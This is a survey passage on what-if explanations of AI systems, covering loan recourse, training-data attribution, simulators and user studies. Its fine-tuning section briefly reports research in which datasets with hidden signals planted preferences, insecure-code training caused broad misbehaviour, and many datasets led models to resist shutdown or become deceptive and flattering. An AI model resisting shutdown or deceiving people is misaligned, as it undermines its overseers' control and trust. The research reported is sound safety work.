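People also ask about the model itself. In Eifler and colleagues' user study, some participants without explanations wanted to know whether they could leave a guitar at the music lesson. A list of conflicting goals doesn't answer that, because the conflicts are worked out with the rules about guitars already fixed.

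### Asking in ordinary language

Most users can't write constraints in a planner's formal language, so researchers have started using language models to translate for them. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a what-if question into a small change to the code of a mathematical model. A solver then computes the new supply plan, and the language model explains the result in words. The answer should come from the solver even if a language model could plan well by itself, because the user wants to know what the solver would do.

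*OptiChat* (2025) handles questions such as what would happen if a company increased its workforce to 35 people. It treats these separately from questions about small changes, because the effect of a small change does not always predict the effect of a large one. For example, one extra unit of battery makes no difference to the delivery robot, but 20 extra units would let it visit all three stops.

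Fouilhé and colleagues tested a chat interface on a harder version of the family scenario, with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. Of the 131 participants, 66 could type questions or click on suggested ones, while the other 65 chose from a fixed list and got template answers. The chat users rated the explanations as more helpful, but their average score of 20.8 out of 27 was not significantly different from the others' 20.5.

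The researchers checked 100 of the chat questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or an answer that bypassed the conflict calculation. But participants could ask only about the 19 existing goals, because the researchers had switched off the translation of new ones. They also didn't measure whether the plain-language answers matched the solver's results.

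Translating a new constraint may be much harder. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, gave four language models planning problems with one extra sentence, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The extra sentence roughly halved the models' performance, whether they wrote the plan themselves or wrote a formal problem for a solver. This result probably overstates the difficulty for a what-if interface, which can start from a planning model that already works. Newer language models may also do better.

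A more persistent risk is that a translator invents a formal version of a request that has none. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested six language models on translation into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The prompt included a warning that some goals might be impossible to express fully, but models still produced formal goals for such requests. If the delivery robot's model contains no information about noise, for example, "avoid noisy streets" might become "avoid main roads". The planner would correctly answer a question the user hadn't asked. Fouilhé and colleagues' interface reduces this risk by showing users its interpretation of their question before giving the answer.

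## What would a trained model do if its parameters or training data changed?

An answer about what a system would do can go out of date even if nothing about the case changes, because the system itself can change. For example, a lender can raise its approval threshold, or a developer can retrain a model on new data. Changing a planner's goals, by contrast, does not change the planner itself.

The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scored 10 under the formula I − 2D, when approval required 20. The lender advised cutting the debt by 5, but raised the threshold to 25 while the applicant was repaying it. The applicant now scores 40 − 2 × 10 = 20, and the lender refuses again. Cutting the debt by 7.5 would have been enough, since 40 − 2 × 7.5 = 25.

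### Advice that survives an update

The smallest change that would get an applicant approved takes them only just to the threshold, so even a slight tightening can undo the advice. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, prove that there is a trade-off between keeping the recommended change small and keeping it valid after the model is updated.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, build a safety margin into the search. Their method, ROAR, looks for the input x″ that minimises

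max over δ of ℓ(f(x″; w + δ), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

Here w stands for the model's current weights, δ is a change to them within a permitted range, ℓ is the penalty for missing approval, c measures the effort of getting from x to x″, and λ sets how much that effort counts. The program finds the δ that most undermines the current advice, adjusts the advice to account for it, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing.

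Suppose the loan rule's weight on debt is 2 now but could end up anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. The worst case for the applicant is 2.5, where 40 − 2.5D is at least 20 only if debt is 8 or less. The robust advice is therefore to cut debt by 7 thousand euros instead of 5 thousand. If the weight stays at 2, the applicant will have repaid 2 thousand euros more than necessary.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR by training one model on an original dataset and another on a changed version, then checking whether advice based on the first model also worked on the second. The table compares ROAR's results for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with those of Ustun and colleagues' search for the easiest permitted action. Cost is the total size of the recommended changes.

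| Change in the data | Easiest action: cost | Still works after update | ROAR: cost | Still works after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors in German credit records | 0.85 | 53% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Later years of US small-business loans | 1.50 | 16% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students at a different Portuguese school | 5.29 | 43% | 10.88 | 67% |

Following the robust advice required two to four times as much change, and a third of it still failed for the students. Larger changes aren't automatically safer, because they help only if the new model also scores them favorably. On the business loans, Wachter and colleagues' method recommended larger changes than ROAR's (3.57), but only 31% of them survived the update.

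ROAR uses a linear approximation of neural networks, which adds another source of error. On the German credit data, 22% of its advice failed even on the original network. The margin also protects people only against updates of about the size the designer expected. If the lender instead promises to honour its advice, the lender takes on the risk of an update and the applicant can make a smaller change.

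### Equally accurate models can give different advice

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that training the same network twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameter values and the order of the examples are random. The two models can then give different outputs for the same input.

Suppose a lender has to choose between two models that make the same number of mistakes on past loans. One approves applicants when I − 2D ≥ 20 and the other when I − D ≥ 35, where I is income and D is debt. Both refuse an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. To be approved, the applicant would have to cut debt by 5 under the first model and by 10 under the second. The lender can't use accuracy on past loans to decide which advice is better, because each piece of advice is correct for its own model.

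The lender could look for a change that works under both rules, such as raising income by 10 or cutting debt by 10. This would protect the applicant if the lender later switched to the other rule. But the applicant might again do more than the current rule requires.

### Removing one training example

The most direct way to find out how a training example affects a model is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the effect without retraining, using influence functions, a technique from statistics.

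Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average *loss*, a measure of error, over n examples. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. This adds a slope of ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on z, so the minimum moves. How far it moves depends on the curvature of the average loss, H: in a steep valley a small step restores the balance, while in a shallow one it takes a large step. The new minimum is where H × (change in θ) + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives

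change in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing the example is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting change in θ by the slope of the loss on a test case gives the estimate:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that the model would do worse on the test case without z, so z was helping.

Suppose a model predicts the same debt for everyone and its loss is half the squared error, so the best prediction is the average. If 100 borrowers owe 10 thousand euros on average and one of them owes 60 thousand, the slope for that borrower, working in thousands, is 10 − 60 = −50 and the curvature is 1. Removing that borrower should change the prediction by −50/100 = −0.5, to 9.5. The true average of the other 99 is 9.49. For a test case with a debt of 5, the slope is 5, so the formula gives an estimated fall in loss of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The actual fall is 2.4.

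Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They chose a test image it had misclassified, then removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retraining the model each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. Some of the harmful training images had the same label as the test image. A strangely written 7, for example, could make the model less likely to recognise another 7.

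### Why the estimate can fail for deep networks

The formula assumes that the average loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and training often stops before reaching any of them. Removing an example used early in training also changes every later step, which may lead the network to a different low point. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the curvature only at the point where training ended. For a large network, H is also too big to calculate in full, so most methods approximate it.

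If two training runs on the same data give different models, even a better formula can at best predict their average behaviour from the data.

### Learning to predict the result of training

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used examples of training runs to learn to predict the results of training. They trained many networks on random subsets of a set of images and recorded each network's output on a chosen test image. They then fitted a linear model, called a *datamodel*, that predicts this output from which training images were included. Each training image gets a weight, and the prediction for a new subset is the sum of the weights of the images in it.

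On new subsets of the training data, the datamodel forecasts almost perfectly matched the average outputs of 100 networks trained on each subset. But someone has to train a large number of networks before a datamodel can make any forecast.

Later work usually scores such methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. The experimenter removes a random share of the training data, retrains the model, records the actual change in the output, and repeats this many times. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, so a method scores 1 if it puts the changes in exactly the right order, even if it gets their sizes wrong. For example, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 would score perfectly against actual changes of 10, 50 and 90.

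Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, greatly improved these scores for deep networks. It fixes the random starting values and the order of the data, so that it analyses one particular model. It then works backwards through the training run, calculating at each step how a slightly different weight on each example would have changed that step and, through the later steps, the final output. Adding up these effects gives the exact slope of the output with respect to each example's weight, which earlier methods only approximated.

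Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier when 1% of the training data was removed, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in these tests.

The scores fall as more data is removed, because a slope calculated with all the data present predicts the effect of larger removals less accurately. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on 500 test cases per model. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it scored above 0.99 in both tests.

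MAGIC's main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. Each test case requires its own pass through the training run, and each pass takes three to five times as much computing as the training itself. For 500 test cases, that is at least 1,500 times as much. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce this by measuring combinations of test cases in a single pass. With 50 to 100 passes instead of 500, their best method scored between 0.34 and 0.55 with 1% removed, which beat the other practical methods but was far below the full calculation.

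These tests removed examples at random, but people often want to know the effect of removing a group of similar examples. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a painting. Removing either copy may change nothing, because the other is still there. A method that adds up individual effects would then predict that removing both also changes nothing, even if it would change the model. Gunn (2026) criticises adding effects in this way in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, partly because more computing can't reduce the resulting error.

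Gunn's alternative also accounts for how examples interact. He proves that it can predict the effect of removing a few examples to any desired accuracy if training is *stable*, meaning roughly that interactions shrink quickly as they get more complicated. Halving the error takes about four times as much computing. So far, the evidence that real training is stable comes from a few experiments on a tiny language model, so it is unclear whether the guarantee holds for large ones.

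### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

MAGIC starts from a completed training run, but a developer about to fine-tune a language model wants a forecast before the run. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset, and its effects can be surprising. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code.

One way to predict how training data would change a model is to use *persona vectors*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the average activations for text that shows a trait, such as flattery, minus the average for text that doesn't. If the activations for a training dataset lie further along the flattery vector than those for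 the model's own answers, fine-tuning on that dataset may make the model more flattering.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method against real fine-tuning. They averaged the model's activations on a dataset, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and counted how often a behaviour appeared. The datasets looked harmless but contained hidden signals meant to make the model favour a particular animal, place or politician. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

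| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the increase, and the one for New York City had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer forecasting in practice would have to choose the multiple before knowing the outcome. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

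Another approach is to have a language model read the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. A language model reads samples of the data and rates how strongly they encourage that fault and how broadly they encourage bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the fault has emerged in other models and how often the model being fine-tuned already shows it.

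The researchers tested the system on datasets and models it had not seen, including models stronger than those it had learned from. Given a random pair of cases, one in which the fault emerged and one in which it didn't, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and leading language models without the system achieved between 48% and 65%. But the researchers measured faults with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation.

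Experts find this kind of forecast hard too. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed fine-tuning datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since most datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time.

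That 86% overstates how well the model understood the data. In only 57% of cases did it name the behaviour the dataset was designed to cause. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused, so giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. The datasets also came from a search for side effects that are hard to foresee, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

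### Who can use these answers

Forecasts about training data mainly help developers, who can still change the data. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to calculate how giving each demonstration more or less weight would affect a system that learns by imitation. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) lists the concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in a dataset, so that a developer can decide before training which ones the model should learn.

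Acting on a forecast doesn't always help. Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecast to remove suspicious examples from a set of ordinary conversations. Models trained on the remaining data did better on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit when tested in longer conversations.

Robust recourse recommends a specific change, so a loan applicant can use it directly, but only someone with access to the lender's model can calculate it. The effect of training data could also matter to people outside the company, such as an artist, in Gunn's example, who suspects that a model's output depends on their work. A developer could estimate how likely that output would have been if the artist's work had not been in the training data. The artist could use the estimate in a dispute, but couldn't check it without the training data and the records of the training run.

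## What would the system do if a person acted differently?

A loan application doesn't react to the lender's software, so anyone can change one figure and rerun the model. People do react, so predicting what a system would do if a person acted differently also means predicting how that person would respond to the system. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes only if the next lane has a gap of at least 20 metres. The gap is 15 metres, so the car stays where it is. If the driver behind the gap had eased off the accelerator, the gap would have been 22 metres two seconds later, and the car would have switched on its indicator. Some drivers would then have let it in. Others would have sped up and narrowed the gap to 17 metres, and the car would have stayed in its lane.

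Rerunning the car's software with a larger gap gives only the car's first response. What happens next depends on the other driver, how the car responds to that driver, and anyone else nearby. Answering the question therefore requires a simulator or some other model of everyone involved. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining groups of agents, describes the basic procedure, which is to override one agent's actions and let the other agents and the environment respond as they normally would.

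These later responses can account for much of the outcome. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The AI recommended a treatment in each round, and the clinician could override it. For one run in which the treatment failed, they used Pearl's three steps to estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. They attributed 54.4% of the override's effect to the patient's condition, 26.5% to the AI's later recommendations and 19.1% to the clinician's own later decisions.

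### Explaining behaviour by querying a simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, describe AXIS, a system in which a language model runs simulations and then writes an explanation from the results. It works with any simulator that lets a program override the agents' actions. Gyevnár and colleagues used a two-dimensional driving simulator in which every vehicle follows a planning algorithm. The language model can send four kinds of query:

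- ADD inserts a vehicle with a given starting state and goal.
- REMOVE takes a vehicle out from the start.
- WHATIF makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time.
- WHAT returns a vehicle's state or action at a given time.

When a user asks a question, AXIS first converts the recorded positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text. The language model chooses a query, the simulator runs it, and AXIS converts the result into text too, including scores such as journey time and smoothness. The language model then drafts an explanation and chooses another query. After ten rounds, or earlier if the model replies that it needs no more information, it writes a final explanation based on everything so far.

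In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of the self-driving car, vehicle 0, and brakes to turn right at a junction. Vehicle 0 moves into the left lane. A user asks what would have happened if vehicle 1 hadn't changed lanes. A WHATIF query can keep vehicle 1 in its original lane. In the simulations that two of the language models described, vehicle 0 then stayed in its lane too. Removing vehicle 1 had the same result. Vehicle 0 had to slow down a lot when a query forced it to stay behind vehicle 1. These runs show that vehicle 1 caused the lane change and that moving over saved time.

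The answer can also depend on when the other driver does something different. In one scenario, vehicle 1 slows down on the main road to turn left at a crossroads, and vehicle 0 uses the opportunity to turn right out of a side road. A user might ask what would have happened if vehicle 1 had gone straight on. If vehicle 1 had never slowed down, vehicle 0 would presumably have waited. But in another scenario, vehicle 1 slows down in the same way, then speeds up again and goes straight on, colliding with vehicle 0, which is already turning. WHATIF queries therefore include the time at which the behaviour changes.

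### How good are the explanations?

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on 22 questions about ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Two scenarios included an erratic driver and three included a hidden vehicle. Five language models wrote explanations using the simulator and, as a baseline, using only the recorded scenario. The reader was also a language model, Claude 3.5, which scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's description, then chose vehicle 0's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each. The table shows the results without and with AXIS.

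| Model writing the explanation | Correctness | Goal predicted | Manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, Claude chose the right goal 56% of the time and the right manoeuvre 53% of the time. With AXIS explanations, accuracy averaged over the five models was 66% for goals but only 57% for manoeuvres. The differences also amount to few answers, because there were only 22 questions. GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73%, for example, is three more correct answers.

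The gains in correctness are probably overstated, because for each question Gyevnár and colleagues counted only the AXIS draft that Claude had rated highest, while the baseline had one attempt. When all drafts were averaged, AXIS sometimes made predictions worse. In the collision scenario, Claude chose the right manoeuvre every time after reading the baseline explanations by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and never after reading their AXIS drafts. This may be because the drafts also described simulated runs in which the vehicles did something else.

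The prediction test covered only what vehicle 0 did in the recorded scenario, so it doesn't show whether a reader could predict how the car would respond to a driver who behaved differently. It also involved no people, although Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study that does. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered significantly more prediction questions correctly when explanations covered how the agents' tasks depended on one another than when they described each agent separately.

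### When nobody can replay the episode

AXIS can rerun an episode because it has the simulator and the agents' policies, but someone investigating a company's proprietary system may have only a recording. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows what an investigator needs to answer a what-if question in that case.

In one experiment, an agent faces two identical rooms, each containing a red and a green reward. One gate opens at random, and the episode ends when the agent takes a reward. Suppose the left gate opens and an unknown agent takes the red reward. To find out what it would have done if the right gate had opened, an analyst with full access could reset the episode, open the right gate and watch.

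Without that access, Déletang and colleagues relied on knowledge of similar agents. They trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green ones, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. Before they saw it act, the probability that it would take red was 0.5. After it took red once, the probability that it was the red-seeking type was 0.996, and the probability that it would also have taken red if it had gone through the other gate was 0.992.

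The last figure follows from the one before. A red-seeking agent takes red with probability of about 0.996, and a green-seeking agent takes red by mistake with probability of about 0.004, which gives 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992.

Nearly all of this confidence comes from the assumption that only two types of agent exist. Suppose there were a third, equally common type that takes red in the left room and green in the right. The observation would fit this type and the red-seeking type equally well, so the probability of red through the right gate would drop to about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues conclude that an analyst can't make a meaningful claim about what a particular agent would have done without a suitable reference class, meaning a population of similar agents the analyst already knows something about. Even with a reference class, the analyst can't check the claim by experiment.

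This problem affects every question about a person's behaviour, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state. A developer may be able to replay the AI system exactly but would still have to guess this person's response from what other people do.

### Poor models of people

A dispute about a crash shows how much can depend on that guess. In January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside hit a child in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also reports that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

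The self-driving safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this comparison starts only when the child comes into view. He argues that a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. The crash happened in a school zone at about 8:30 in the morning, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator.

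Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. If Waymo's simulated human also started at 17 mph, that amount is 17² − 14² = 93. By this rough calculation, a driver with the same reactions who approached at less than about 10 mph (√93 ≈ 9.6) would have stopped before reaching the child. Waymo's figure may be right for a driver who reacts only to the child, but it doesn't show what a careful driver would have done.

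Simulated traffic has a similar weakness. Developers often train simulated drivers to imitate recorded ones, but a recording shows only how people responded to what the car actually did. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated traffic in 2,636 recorded scenes by giving the automated car a new path, such as a different turn or a sudden stop, and letting a model control the surrounding vehicles. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, at least one hit the car in 83% of scenes.

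Learned models did much better, but they were still far less reliable than they had looked in ordinary tests. The three models that best matched the recordings caused about 0.01 collisions with the car per scene when they controlled every vehicle, including the car, and about 0.14 when the car followed its new path. Part of the increase comes from the test itself, because a model that controls all the vehicles can coordinate them. But a closer match to the recordings didn't guarantee better reactions. One model matched the recordings better than a similar model did but reacted slightly worse.

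A simulated driver's response can also be inaccurate even if it avoids a collision, since a real driver might have braked later or refused to give way. Recordings contain no responses to manoeuvres the car never made, so people evaluated *ReactDrive* (2026), a driving simulator that generates video, by judging which simulated responses looked more plausible.

For chatbots and other language-model agents, researchers can compare simulated users directly with real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same AI agent serving them. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom complained. GPT-4o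 was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs.

A developer who used such a simulator to predict how the agent would treat a vague or angry customer could easily get the wrong answer. Better instructions may not fix this. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told a model how real customers behave. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

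*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were also a poorer substitute for speakers of African American and Indian English than for other people. Some faults in simulated users are hard to detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three sets of tests missed a simulated user's bias towards one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' rankings.

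### Errors in the simulated world

Even if the simulator models people perfectly, it can get the physical world wrong. Many recent simulators are *world models*, which learn from data to predict what follows an action. *WALL-SS* (2026) tested a world model in 600 comparisons, each pairing a simulated run with a real one that had the same robot control software and starting position. In 45 of the 332 pairs in which the real robot failed (13.6%), the simulated robot succeeded. This error is more dangerous than the reverse for someone asking whether a different action would have been safe.

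Other world models err in the opposite direction. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) replayed the same driving actions in a learned model and in the environment it was trained to imitate, and found that the model predicted too many severe failures, such as collisions. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that world models for robots tended to underestimate performance, but further training on real runs raised the correlation between simulated and real results to 0.87.

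Errors can also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. Suppose a simulator adds an error of 0.1 metres to a car's position at each step, and any existing error grows by 20% per step. The total is about 0.7 metres after 5 steps and 19 metres after 20. If existing errors shrink by 20% instead, the total never exceeds 0.5 metres. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several world models and found that one had a low error at first, but its error then grew exponentially, while the others' errors changed less. A simulator can therefore do better in a short test but worse at predicting many steps ahead.

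New observations can limit such errors. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) used 20-step predictions to rank six ways of estimating a simulated robot's position. With sensor readings at every step, the ranking agreed closely with how well the robot then followed its path (a rank correlation of 0.916). Without readings, the correlation fell to 0.774, and the top-ranked method was not the best one in 18 of 24 conditions.

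Unlike a forecast, a simulation of what would have happened yesterday can't be updated with new readings, because nobody can measure a situation that never occurred. Stopping the simulation early limits the error but may leave out the consequence that matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a simulation's accuracy over a short period doesn't establish safety over a longer one. For example, a lane change might look safe for the first three seconds but leave the car with nowhere to go after ten.

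## Do what-if and how-to explanations help people predict an AI system?

A correct answer to one what-if question may not help anyone predict the next case. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and explains that it would have approved the application if the debt had been 10. A clerk who has read this explanation then sees a new applicant with an income of 46 and a debt of 14. The system will refuse this applicant too, because income minus twice the debt gives a score of only 46 − 28 = 18. The clerk can't work this out, because the explanation didn't show how much weight the system gives to income.

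Researchers measure how much an explanation helps by using *prediction tests*, in which people say what the system does in a case without seeing its output.

### How prediction tests work

In one kind of test, people predict the system's output on a new case, such as whether it will approve the second applicant. Researchers in this field call this "forward simulation", even when the new case isn't a changed version of an earlier one. In the other kind, people name a change that would alter the output, such as cutting the second applicant's debt by 1.

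A score on either test means little without a baseline. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested students on a model that classified people's incomes. The students correctly predicted about 71% of its outputs before they saw any explanations. If the study had tested them only afterwards, a score of 75% might have looked like a success for the explanations, although common sense and a few examples would have accounted for most of it.

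People can also score well without understanding the model. If a model is usually right, anyone who knows the right answer can predict its output. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. When they tested predictions on new cases, they showed explanations only for other cases, because some explanations reveal the output. LIME's, for example, include the model's predicted probability. They also required an answer for every case, so that an explanation that applied to only a few cases couldn't get a high score from those alone.

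Asking people whether an explanation was helpful is a poor substitute for testing their predictions, though it is much easier. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the income data, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with anything from a 2.6-point fall in accuracy to a 5.3-point rise.

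*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six styles of explanation for decisions such as loan refusals. People's preferences varied with the person and the type of decision. Explanations that contrasted the decision with an alternative were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand.

### "Why" explanations worked better for novices

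Lim, Dey and Avrahami distinguished "what if" and "how to" questions in 2009 and tested explanations that answered them. In two experiments with a total of 211 participants, they showed people examples of how a system behaved, gave them different types of explanation and tested their understanding. "Why" explanations improved understanding more than "what if" or "how to" explanations did.

They suggest that novices may try uninformative cases. Someone exploring the loan rule might try debts of 14, 13 and 12 and get three refusals, which show only that the highest acceptable debt is below 12. Trying 10 and 11 would locate the threshold. A "why" explanation doesn't depend on which cases the user tries.

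The result is therefore evidence against having beginners use a what-if tool on their own. It is weaker evidence about what-if answers that a program or an expert has chosen for them.

### Five explanations, few clear gains

Hase and Bansal's participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They made more than 2,100 predictions about models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and models that classified incomes.

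In the test with new cases, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for the new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the test with edited cases, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without explanations and then with them.

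The five types of explanation were:

- LIME, which gives the approximate weight of each feature.
- Anchor, which gives a condition that nearly guarantees the output.
- Prototype, which shows a similar case from the training data and the features that matter to the comparison.
- Decision boundary, which shows a series of edits that ends with a different output.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

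The table shows students' baseline accuracy and how many percentage points it changed after they saw explanations. The first two columns group the results by type of data, and the last two group them by type of test. Statistically significant changes are in bold.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
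| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out useful effects. For the decision-boundary method, which is the closest of the five to a counterfactual explanation, the true effect on edited cases could plausibly be anywhere from a 9-point fall to a 14-point rise.

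One failure shows why a single counterfactual may not help. The model labelled a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and students had to predict its output after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The decision-boundary explanation showed a different set of edits that would have made the output negative. Students had no good way to tell whether the two sets were alike in the ways that affected the model's output. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive output, but this didn't show what the output would be without it. Only 7 of the 13 responses students gave after seeing explanations were correct.

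LIME may have worked better on incomes because people can reuse a list of weights. If the clerk knows that each unit of debt lowers the score by two points and each unit of income raises it by one, they can calculate any applicant's score, whereas a single counterfactual gives them one more case to remember.

### Counterfactual explanations compared with reasons

Most of the almost 120 papers on counterfactual methods in one review never tested how well people understood the explanations, according to Celar and Byrne (2023), who cite the review in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*.

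Celar and Byrne's experiments compared counterfactual explanations with ordinary reasons. Participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read that a woman would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and others read that she was under it because she had drunk little. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. Other participants did the same task with an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, using the same numbers under unfamiliar names.

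The 177 participants in this experiment rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the reasons, but didn't predict more accurately with them. Average accuracy was 66% for the alcohol app and 56% for the chemical app, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyone received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind was better than none. Celar and Byrne cite an earlier study by Warren and colleagues in which predictions tended to be more accurate with either kind of explanation than with plain descriptions.

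The explanations also contained little that people could use to predict the system's decisions. "If she had drunk more" gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and all the cases were close to the legal limit, where the size matters most.

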